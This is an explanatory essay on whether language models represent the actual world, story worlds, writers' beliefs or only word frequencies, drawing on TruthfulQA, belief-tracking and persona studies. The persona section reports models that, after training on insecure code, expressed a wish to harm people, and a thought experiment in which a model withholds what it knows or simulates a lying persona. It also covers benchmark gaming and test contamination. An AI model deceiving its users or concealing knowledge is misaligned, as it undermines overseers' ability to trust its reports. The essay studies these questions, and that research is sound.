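Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, tested whether models had a stable picture of the world that a story could alter. They gave nine models 885 statements, ranging from facts to conspiracy theories and fiction, each in five wordings. In one wording the user asked whether the statement was true, while in others the user declared a belief and asked for agreement. Only GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model, zephyr-7b-alpha, were fairly consistent. GPT-3 agreed both with a user who thought affirmative action necessary in schools and with one who thought it unnecessary. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are of historical interest.

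The contradictions also have more than one explanation. Khatun and Brown took them as a sign that most of the models had no stable world to work from. A proponent of simulators would answer that a user who states a belief changes the prompt, and that a simulated flatterer would agree with both users. When four of the models had to write stories in which a fictional statement was true, in every story unicorns were thought not to exist until someone found one deep in the jungle. None took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown compared this to parroting, but it also looks like minimal departure taken too far, since each story starts in our world and adds a single unicorn.

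Pichler and Pagel tested truth within stories directly in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote German sentences about two short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's *Das Brot*, and labelled each sentence true or false by one of three principles drawn from Lewis: what the story states, what agrees with present-day knowledge, or what agrees with knowledge at the time of publication. After discarding sentences on which the annotators disagreed, they had 68 to 74 for each story and principle. They also wrote 170 sentences about short newspaper articles to test the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that understanding a language means knowing the conditions under which its sentences are true.

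Four assistants, including Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the sentences. The scores below are the best F1 scores, all from Gemini Flash. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. Always giving the more common label would have scored about 0.4.

| A sentence is true if it agrees with | Schnitzler | Borchert |
|---|---|---|
| what the story states | 1.000 | 0.986 |
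| present-day knowledge | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| knowledge at the time of publication | 0.905 | 0.868 |

The best score on the newspaper articles was 0.953. So the best model was almost perfect on what a story states and somewhat worse on what a reader has to supply. Ambiguous sentences probably don't explain the drop for Borchert, since the two annotators agreed almost completely on his sentences. Explaining Lewis's principles in the prompt lowered scores by 0.16 on average, though the effect varied greatly between models. With one such prompt, Claude failed completely on a task where Gemini was almost perfect. Guessing would have got about half the answers right, so Claude's problem may have been the answer format more than the story.

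These results show that a current assistant can keep track of what is true in a story, but not how it does so, because a model with one world and a list of exceptions would give the same answers as a model with many worlds. Pichler and Pagel acknowledge that their method can't distinguish real agreement with a theory from surface conformity. They also tried having the models complete a sentence with its label, as a plain text predictor would, but the assistants did badly, so we can learn little about base models from this experiment.

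Another of their tests bears more closely on whether a prompt picks out a set of worlds. It uses the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser's idea that texts contain gaps for the reader to fill, and it allows a third answer, that the story leaves the matter open. A model that represented a story as a set of worlds should do well on this test, because the open questions are the ones on which the worlds differ, like the size of Holmes's liver. The best scores were only 0.752 for Schnitzler and 0.783 for Borchert. Choosing among three answers is harder than choosing between two, and 60 sentences per story is a small sample. But a model that filled the gaps from the single most likely world would also do worse on this test than on the others.

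## The case for models of writers and their beliefs

The novelist who makes Perth the capital of Australia presumably knows that it is really Canberra, while the forum user who writes Sydney doesn't. If somebody points out the error, the forum user may apologise or argue, but we wouldn't expect the novelist to do either. Because such differences affect what comes next, a third view holds that a text predictor mainly needs to represent who is probably writing, what they believe and what they want. It then continues the text as that writer would.

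Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out this view using a standard account of action, on which people form intentions from their beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry intends to take an umbrella. Likewise, a writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something and produces a text U. The probability of the text is then

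$$P(U) = \sum_{B,D} P(B,D) \sum_{I} P(I \mid B,D)\, P(U \mid I)$$

The corpus contains only texts, so the writers' beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) are latent variables, but a model can predict the texts better by inferring them. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Knowing what else people who believe this also believe helps more in predicting the rest of the sentence than knowing botany, which is of little use here.

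Andreas also gave a GPT-3 model a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong. The model thus distinguished Pat's belief from the fact. Its output wasn't always this coherent. In another sample, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that they ate it as a child because she always made it.

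### The incoherent encyclopaedia

To find out whether a network could learn about authors from text alone, Andreas invented an encyclopaedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes.

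Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM language model on them. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, here 512 numbers long. Nothing in the articles identified the author's type.

Of the articles that the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A network that ignored authorship and mixed statements freely would have produced almost only O-type articles. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type in 98% of the articles that Andreas hadn't used to fit the probe.

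We can work out how the opening of an article, or a prompt, selects an author. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that authors pick statements at random. An A-type author always writes statements from A, an O-type author does so half the time and a B-type author never does. After k statements, all from A, the probability of an A-type author is

$$P(\text{A-type} \mid k \text{ statements from A}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-k}}$$

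This probability is 67% after one statement and 97% after five. A single statement from B then reduces it to zero, because only an O-type author writes both kinds. Even a perfect reader would misjudge an O-type author whose first five statements all came from one set, which happens in 1 article in 48. If each statement is one token, the best possible score for the probe is therefore 97.9%. On these assumptions, the network had kept nearly all the information in the text about its author.

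Andreas could also select an author without a prompt. He averaged the network's state over A-type articles and started the network from that average. It then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

The experiment leaves a lot out, as Andreas acknowledges. Real authors write for a purpose rather than listing facts at random, and their beliefs are too complicated to list. Some text comes from automated processes without intention. More importantly here, every author in the toy world writes exactly what they believe, so a proponent of narrated worlds could say that the network inferred which world an article described and inferred nothing about its author. The O-type articles are a little awkward for that reading, because a person can easily hold contradictory beliefs but no possible world fits a contradiction.

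A prompt to a real model can describe the author the model should imitate. Andreas cites a test on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model must already have contained some true answers that it didn't give by default.

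### Belief, assertion and story

To separate a model of writers from a model of narrated worlds, we need writers who don't believe what they write. Suppose an army has lost a border town and the editor of a state newspaper knows it. The editor writes three texts that mention the town, and a trusting reader writes a fourth.

| Text | What the writer believes | What the writer asserts | What holds in the text |
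|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's article | The town fell | The town is safe | The town is safe |
| Editor's letter to a sister | The town fell | The town fell | The town fell |
| Editor's novel | The town fell | Nothing | The war never began |
| Reader's forum post | The town is safe | The town is safe | The town is safe |

The article and the forum post describe the same world, but they should continue differently. The reader might mention plans to visit an aunt in the town on Friday. The editor will avoid anything others could check, and may tell the sister to leave her own town soon.

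Suppose half the articles that call the town safe come from writers who know it is not, and that sincere writers invite foreign reporters to visit 30% of the time, while insincere writers do so 2% of the time. An invitation then raises the chance that the writer is sincere from 50% to about 94%, so the predictor should expect more named streets and eyewitnesses in the next paragraph. A predictor that tracked only the narrated world would not make this adjustment unless it had learned separately that invitations and eyewitnesses tend to occur together.

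*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) defines the same distinction in logic. A statement is honest if the speaker believes it, and true if it holds in the speaker's environment. The reader's post and the article are both false, but only the post is honest. A liar with bad information could make a dishonest statement that is true. The scheme assumes that speakers take whatever they don't believe to be false, so it can't describe a propagandist who has no opinion about the town and doesn't care. Such propagandists may be common, and a predictor would need to represent them too.

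Fiction is more complicated because characters have beliefs too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. If the author intended the mistake, another character may well point it out, but no character will if the author doesn't know any better.

Inferring beliefs from text is hard even for people. We can often check what someone believes by what they do, as when an official calls a bridge safe but avoids crossing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that purely conversational models have no clear line between acting and speaking, and that many different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. For instance, a sincere writer who dislikes reporters could show the same caution as the editor.

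### What models represent about characters and writers

There is good evidence that language models can track what different characters believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and may or may not see what the other does. They asked models what one character believed about a container. To see how the models produced their answers, they ran a model on two stories and copied its activations from one run into the other.

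In one example, beer came first in the original story and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. In the other story, the right answer was tea, which came first. Copying middle-layer activations from the other story into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's run on the original changed its answer from coffee to beer. Beer was wrong for both stories, but it was the first drink in the original, so the activations had apparently carried "the first drink" and not "tea". Copying activations from later layers changed the answer to tea. The model had evidently linked each character, container and drink by their order in the story, then looked up the drink. When one character could see the other, according to the story, the model retrieved what the observed character had done and added it to the observer's beliefs.

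This is much stronger evidence about how a model works inside than a correct answer alone. But Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the models got right, and those stories named each character and said who could see whom. The editor's article, by contrast, doesn't mention that its writer knows the town fell.

The evidence on assertion is weaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means vouching for it. It makes more sense if a pupil has to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". This setting raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15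 points for an ordinary sentence. So most of the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud.

But the models didn't seem to do this by thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker who has evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. When asked what this person could say, the models allowed only the denial of the claim. But when asked who could say the paradoxical sentence, they included this same person. Some models also named G. E. Moore, the philosopher who described the paradox, in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, so they were probably applying a rule they had read about. These results count against the strongest form of the view, in which a model works out what people will say from what they believe. However, the models were asked for judgements, and a model might use information about speakers when it predicts text even if it doesn't use it in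 such judgements.

Models store a lot about individual writers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown.

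These were assistants answering a direct question, so the results don't show that a model identifies the writer whenever it predicts text. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, come closer to showing this. They used only a model's token probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carried over to another, and could often tell whether the two had the same author. The method worked better with larger models. However, a model could imitate the editor's style perfectly without representing whether the editor thinks the town fell.

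### The persona selection model

The best-known current form of the view is the *persona selection model*, which concerns assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea isn't new, citing Andreas among others.

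In their account, each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the developer trains the model to give response y to input x, personas that would respond that way become more probable:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_j P(y_j \mid x_j, \text{persona})$$

The result is still a distribution over personas, so a conversation can shift it further.

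This would explain some odd results about how training generalises. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, later claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, the training examples fit a certain kind of person, and the model took on other traits of that person. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change did not appear, presumably because complying with a request isn't a sign of malice.

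Evidence also comes from activity inside models. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity that controlled much of the bad behaviour after such training. The same pattern had been active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. To find a direction for "evil", for example, they took the average difference between its activations when it wrote about an evil character and a harmless one. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still made it show the corresponding traits. This supports the claim that post-training draws on characters from pre-training. But the study tested four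 character traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour), not beliefs about the world.

Pre-training alone may also have less effect than the theory suggests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to build a desired character into a model from the first token. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training.

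On the forum where *the persona selection model* also appeared, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed harmless after training on such code. One author replied that the code looked too egregious for honest carelessness, and that the bird names were harder to explain away. The commenter largely conceded the second point.

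A calculation suggests that the objection has some force. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and leave a security hole in 90% of tasks, while the rest are careless and do so in 30%. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice only to 3%, but ten in a row raise it above 99%. If we add some well-meaning but incompetent programmers who also leave holes in 90% of tasks, the examples fit them as well as the malicious ones, and malice may remain improbable. The prediction therefore depends on which personas the model has learned and how common they are, which nobody can yet determine in advance. The models that researchers trained this way behaved maliciously only rarely, though more often than before.

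Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant persona explains everything. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's turn in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. In its continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many such tests, the base model gave both outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had changed the model's predictions even for text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, adds that the theory may fit less well as post-training gets longer. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* agrees that selecting personas works but considers the theory an incomplete account even of today's systems.

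They return to the difference between belief and assertion in one of their thought experiments. Suppose a model has learned two personas, Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no persona lies, although the system as a whole withholds what it has learned. The two versions give the same answers, so only examining the model's internals could tell them apart. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) investigates the related question of whether a model that plays a historical figure also represents that figure's beliefs as true.

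### Do models of belief need facts?

Andreas argues that if the writers in a corpus disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a given claim, because only the writers it simulates have beliefs. Critics can reply that a model of many people's beliefs still needs facts to compare them against. To predict the editor's evasions, for example, a model has to infer that the editor knows the town fell, which is hard to do without some representation of what happened and who would have heard about it.

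In symbols, let bᵢ be the beliefs and aᵢ the aims of the writer of document i. If the actual world w affects what people believe, the probability of the D documents in the corpus is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_D) = \sum_w P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{D} \sum_{b_i, a_i} P(b_i, a_i \mid w)\, P(x_i \mid b_i, a_i)$$

This is the one-world view with writers added between the world and the text. Andreas's formula has no variable w for the world, and it draws each writer from a population whose beliefs are taken as given.

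Defenders of that simpler picture can answer that agreement among writers can replace w. If writers mostly agree, storing one shared set of answers and each writer's departures from it takes less space than storing every opinion separately, as with the map of towns and its misprints. So a predictor that models only writers would still benefit from storing the shared answers. But these are just the majority opinion, which is wrong wherever most writers make the same mistake.

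TruthfulQA tests such cases, so a predictor that relied on agreement among all writers would fail it. The Professor Smith prompt helped, so GPT-3 had apparently also learned something about what careful writers say. According to the truthful-persona hypothesis, models group writers who are usually right into one persona. But conspiracy theorists also agree with each other, so the model also needs a way to distinguish which group is reliable.

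The articles in the incoherent encyclopaedia would be the same whether every statement in A were true and every contrary statement in B false, or the other way round. The network could therefore identify the author's type almost perfectly and still have no information about which authors were right. For agreement to be enough, A-type authors would also have to agree with sources that didn't copy from them, such as laboratory logs or railway timetables, more often than B-type authors do.

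## The case that the model records only what people say

On the sceptical view, large language models are in the same position as the network that Andreas trained on the incoherent encyclopaedia, except that they are trained on far more text. The training loss refers only to words, so on this view a model learns how often people say things and which things they say together, and "truth" is our name for the common assertions. Some toy experiments define the true answer as the most frequent one.

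A crude version of this view is easy to refute, because a model that always gave the most common answer would never predict Perth in the novel. The serious version counts words in context. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains it in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025). Training fits a probability model to the distribution of text in the corpus, and a prompt selects the part of that distribution that follows such an opening. Most prompts are new, so the model also has to treat some different-looking passages as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. In a simple version, each earlier context cⱼ, with its next word xⱼ, gets a weight K for its similarity to the present context c:

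$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_j K(c, c_j)\,[x_j = x]}{\sum_j K(c, c_j)}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the earlier passage continued with x and 0 otherwise. Suppose nine encyclopaedia passages continue with Canberra and ten forum posts with Sydney. If the prompt reads like an encyclopaedia, and each encyclopaedia passage gets a weight of 1 and each post 0.1, Canberra gets 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the prompt reads like a forum post and the weights swap, Canberra gets about 8%. The formula has no variable for the actual world, a narrated world or a writer.

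### Words without a world

Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument that text alone can't teach a model more than what people say. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they distinguish the *form* of language, such as marks on a page, from its *meaning*, the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this relation, because its data contains the expressions but not what speakers intended by them.

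In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies from patterns in the messages alone. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

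This argument also challenges the view that models represent writers, since the octopus has no access to anyone's intentions. Even knowing what speakers intend would not establish what is true, because, as Bender and Koller point out, speakers can be mistaken or lie. They add that words may not occur in the same proportions as the things they describe, and give four-legged dogs as an example. Nearly all dogs have four legs, but people seldom say so because listeners assume it.

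When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a small early model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice. That alone doesn't refute the argument, partly because many current models also learn from pictures and human feedback, and so from more than form. But Bender and Koller also claimed that an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people keep finding new things to say. No model can do that, yet current models do answer new messages, so they must have learned something more general than memorised replies.

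The argument also does not directly address the question here. An octopus that intercepted enough messages about walking times could work out a map of an island without knowing what a beach looks like. Similarly, a model might be unable to recognise Canberra in a photograph and still record that parliament, the High Court and the prime minister's office are in one city.

### Indifference and incoherence

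Some philosophers argue that a chatbot's false statements are *bullshit*, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for its truth, rather than lies or hallucinations. On their account, developers design the model to produce convincing text, and it is right more often than chance only because true sentences are often more likely than false ones. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) agrees that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that they don't have to if they have appropriate guardrails.

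This argument is about the aim of the model's output, not about what the model represents. A politician who doesn't care whether a claim is true may still know that it is false. A model could likewise produce text without regard to truth and still represent Canberra as Australia's capital.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that the models have "no conception of truth and falsity". They compare models to library catalogues and markets. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although the market understands nothing, and a language model similarly summarises what people have written. They expect it to be most accurate about situations that are common in its training text and least accurate about rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*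 (2026), describing training as giving up performance in rare cases to improve it in common ones.

Farrell and colleagues concede that models are surprisingly good at abstracting subtle patterns from text, possibly including some that no individual person can see. The later essay also accepts that networks use abstractions internally and that some of these may match no human concept. But if a network can represent a pattern that nobody wrote down, it could also represent a fact about the world, and the comparison with a catalogue doesn't rule this out.

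A milder sceptic accepts that a language model contains many partial models of the world but denies that they form a coherent whole. On this view, the model switches between them like an improvising actor. Asked for the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books, it answers as a physics student would and may have no clear boundary between physics and fantasy. GPT-3.5's answer did mention that bludgers belong to the Harry Potter universe, which weakens the example. Invented citations are better evidence, because a model may supply a reference where one belongs in a text, whether or not the article exists. But switching between partial models isn't incoherent in itself, since a biologist thinking about hormones doesn't start from particle physics either.

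### TruthfulQA and the trend that reversed

For a while, TruthfulQA looked like direct evidence for the frequency view. In 2021, the best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, while one human participant with internet access was truthful on 94%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized GPT-3 answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, but the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

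Odd wording doesn't explain most of this. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's model Gopher, notes that the same trend on the original questions appeared in other model families.

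The scoring matters more, because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. The 58% came from GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to be truthful and to express uncertainty. Here is how that prompt compares with the default one:

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

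Andreas gives 38% for a standard prompt, compared with the 20% here. Nearly all of the improvement came from uninformative answers. That undercuts the inference from Andreas's 58% that a better prompt brings out true answers the model has but doesn't give by default. Some of the small models' truthfulness also came from vague answers. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 10% to 18%. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among given answers, so vagueness isn't the whole explanation.

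The trend soon reversed. Newer models that Lin and colleagues added in an appendix improved with size, but so slowly that a straight-line projection put a model with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48% on the multiple-choice task. They correctly expected faster progress. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level by January 2025 on a new version with two choices per question. The most capable models now often scored highest. Even base models seemed to improve with size, though the creators weren't sure that this held for the new version or for answers that the models wrote themselves.

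Some of these scores may overstate truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-choice version. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on the flaw. But *Judging by the Cover* shows that six surface features, such as the number of words and negations, still help to separate true from false answers in the new version. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that test questions have got into training data.

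If the reversal for base models is real, it refutes the simple prediction that models repeat popular errors more often as they get better at imitating human text, but it doesn't establish that models represent truth. At the same level of general ability, base models did substantially worse than assistants, so post-training produced much of the gain. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. TruthfulQA's creators answer that the benchmark depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which developers can instil in post-training.

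A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that post-training may simply move a model towards the kind of text that careful people write. A larger base model may also be better at recognising that a question about broken mirrors probably comes from a quiz about superstitions, where the true answer is the most likely one. Counting words in context can therefore explain both the original trend and its reversal, so the sceptic's view is hard to refute with a benchmark of this kind.

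### What the frequency view leaves out

The formula depends heavily on its similarity weights. A model can use a railway timetable to predict an atlas only if it treats both as text about the same city. A set of weights that did this well for every pair of documents about Australia would amount to a map of Australia. No document would have to contain that map, just as no line in the table of distances between towns gives any town's coordinates. Evans, who co-created TruthfulQA, later co-wrote *Connecting the Dots*, on how language models can infer such latent structure from scattered training data and put it into words.

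Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java programs can't learn what the programs do, because its training data doesn't show them running. They acknowledge an exception for *unit tests*, which state what a function should return for a given input, but say the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret them. A text predictor doesn't need that help. If a file defines a factorial function and then tests it on 5, the next number is 120, and a model that can work out what the function does will predict it better than one that can't. Memorising common cases would also work for 5, but not for a function that wasn't in the training data.

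They also consider machine translation learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. They say that if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Since they could give the same reply to every success, it is hard to see what a text-only model could do that would count against their conclusion.

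A second kind of evidence would be a model that gives a rare truth instead of a common error. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked for the largest animal that lives in Loch Ness. It named the Loch Ness Monster, then said it was kidding and gave the Atlantic salmon. GPT-3 was a base model, so post-training doesn't explain this answer, and people surely mention the monster far more often than the salmon. But Lin and colleagues didn't count how often each answer occurs in the training text, and people also make the obvious joke before giving the real answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result covers many more popular errors, but it comes after post-training and also lacks those counts.

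### What the four views predict

A sceptic can match any prediction of the other views by letting the similarity weights depend on enough factors. The last column below is therefore for a sceptic who lets the weights depend only on wording, topic and style. The other columns also give each view in a fairly pure form, although the views can be combined.

| | The actual world | Narrated worlds | Writers and their beliefs | What people say |
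|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth as a hidden variable | Yes. A truth probe should work on new topics and on popular errors. | Only truth within a document's world, with a shared default. | Each writer's beliefs come first. Truth matters as far as it explains them. | No. A probe detects common assertions and fails on popular errors. |
| Fictional statements, such as "Perth is the capital" in the novel | The model predicts the sentence but represents it as false. | The model represents it as true for the length of the novel. | The model represents a character who believes it and an author who doesn't. | The sentence is likely in this kind of story, and that is all. |
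| Role-play | The answers change, but the record of the facts doesn't. | What counts as true changes if the role brings its own world. | The represented beliefs change to those of the character. | The wording changes, and there is no separate record of truth to preserve. |
| Source cues | They help the model separate facts from errors, so it learns more from reliable sources. | They indicate which world a text describes. | They indicate what a writer knows and whether the writer is sincere. | They indicate which phrases are likely to follow. |
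| Consistent falsehood | The model resists it if it conflicts with many other facts, but not if it stands alone. | It forms a world of its own, or enters the default if it is common enough. | The model links it to the group that believes or spreads it. | The model learns it in proportion to how often it appears. |
| Dates | The model places facts on one timeline. | Each period is a separate world. | A writer's date limits what the writer can know. | The most frequent answer wins unless the prompt resembles text from another period. |

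## When it pays a predictor to infer who is reliable

The four views disagree about whether a text predictor tracks the truth, or the reliability of writers, at all. In simple cases we can calculate how much it would gain by doing so. Suppose that each document has one unknown source s. The ideal predictor handles this as it handled the undated text about Melbourne, by averaging over what each source would write next. The weight of each source is its probability given the text so far, which follows from Bayes' rule:

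$$P(s \mid \text{text}) \propto P(s)\, P(\text{text} \mid s)$$

Suppose 70% of sources are reliable and get 90% of their statements right, while the other 30% get only 30% right. The first statement in a document is then true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If it turns out to be true, the chance that the source is reliable rises to 0.63/0.72 = 87.5%, and the next statement is true with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.825. If the first statement turns out to be false, the chance that the source is reliable drops to 0.07/0.28 = 25%, and the next statement is more likely false than true.

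| Statements so far | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.72 |
| One true | 87.5% | 0.825 |
| One false | 25% | 0.45 |
| Two true | 95% | 0.87 |
| One true, one false | 50% | 0.60 |
| Two false | 5% | 0.33 |

Here, a false statement is stronger evidence about a source's reliability than a true one. A true statement multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 3 (0.9/0.3), while a false one divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1).

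A predictor that ignores the source has 0.86 bits of uncertainty about whether the next statement is true. Seeing one earlier statement lowers the average to 0.76 bits, and knowing the source with certainty would lower it to 0.59. One earlier statement therefore provides 0.10 of the possible 0.26-bit reduction. The gain is small when spread over all the tokens in a sentence, but it recurs in every document with more than one claim.

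The calculation assumes that the predictor can tell whether the earlier statement was true. It could if it had already learned the relevant facts from other documents, but then we need to explain how it learned them from a corpus in which some sources are wrong.

### What one bit about truth saves

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses an all-or-nothing version of this problem. Its *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In the paper's setup, each document has two subjects and two answers, such as "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the m possible answers. A single bit, T, records which kind of document it is.

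Consider a predictor that has memorised all the correct answers but ignores T. When it reaches the second answer, the correct one has probability α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, because a random draw is occasionally right by luck. Every other answer has probability β = (1 − ρ)/m. The lowest loss it can achieve is the entropy of this distribution:

$$L_{\text{without } T} = -\alpha \log \alpha - (m-1)\,\beta \log \beta$$

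A predictor that uses T pays nothing in true documents, where the answer is certain, and log m in false ones, where all answers are equally likely:

$$L_{\text{with } T} = (1-\rho)\log m$$

As m grows, α approaches ρ and (m − 1)β approaches 1 − ρ. The first loss therefore approaches −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log m. Its last term is exactly the second loss, so subtracting leaves

$$L_{\text{without } T} - L_{\text{with } T} \to -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

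This quantity, the binary entropy of ρ, is 1 bit when half of the documents are true, about 0.72 bits when 80% are, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. At 99%, a predictor that always expects a document to give the correct answer is seldom wrong, so it has little to gain from identifying the false ones.

The predictor still has to infer T, but this is easy when there are many possible answers. With 512 possible answers, a random draw is correct only once in 512 tries, so the first answer almost always shows which kind of document this is. At ρ = 0.5, the saving is then 0.98 bits, close to the limit. With yes/no questions, the saving is only 0.31 bits even if the predictor is given T, because half of the random answers are correct.

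The saving depends entirely on errors clustering. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each answer is true, so that a mistake about France makes a mistake about Churchill no more likely. Seeing the first answer then doesn't help predict the second, and a predictor that ignores T does just as well. The saving shrinks quickly as clustering weakens. If half of all answers are true and the second answer matches the first in truth or falsity 90% of the time, seeing the first answer saves 0.53 bits. If they match 75% of the time, it saves 0.19. Misprints in a good atlas are close to independent, while errors on a page by someone who thinks the moon landings were faked are closer to fully clustered.

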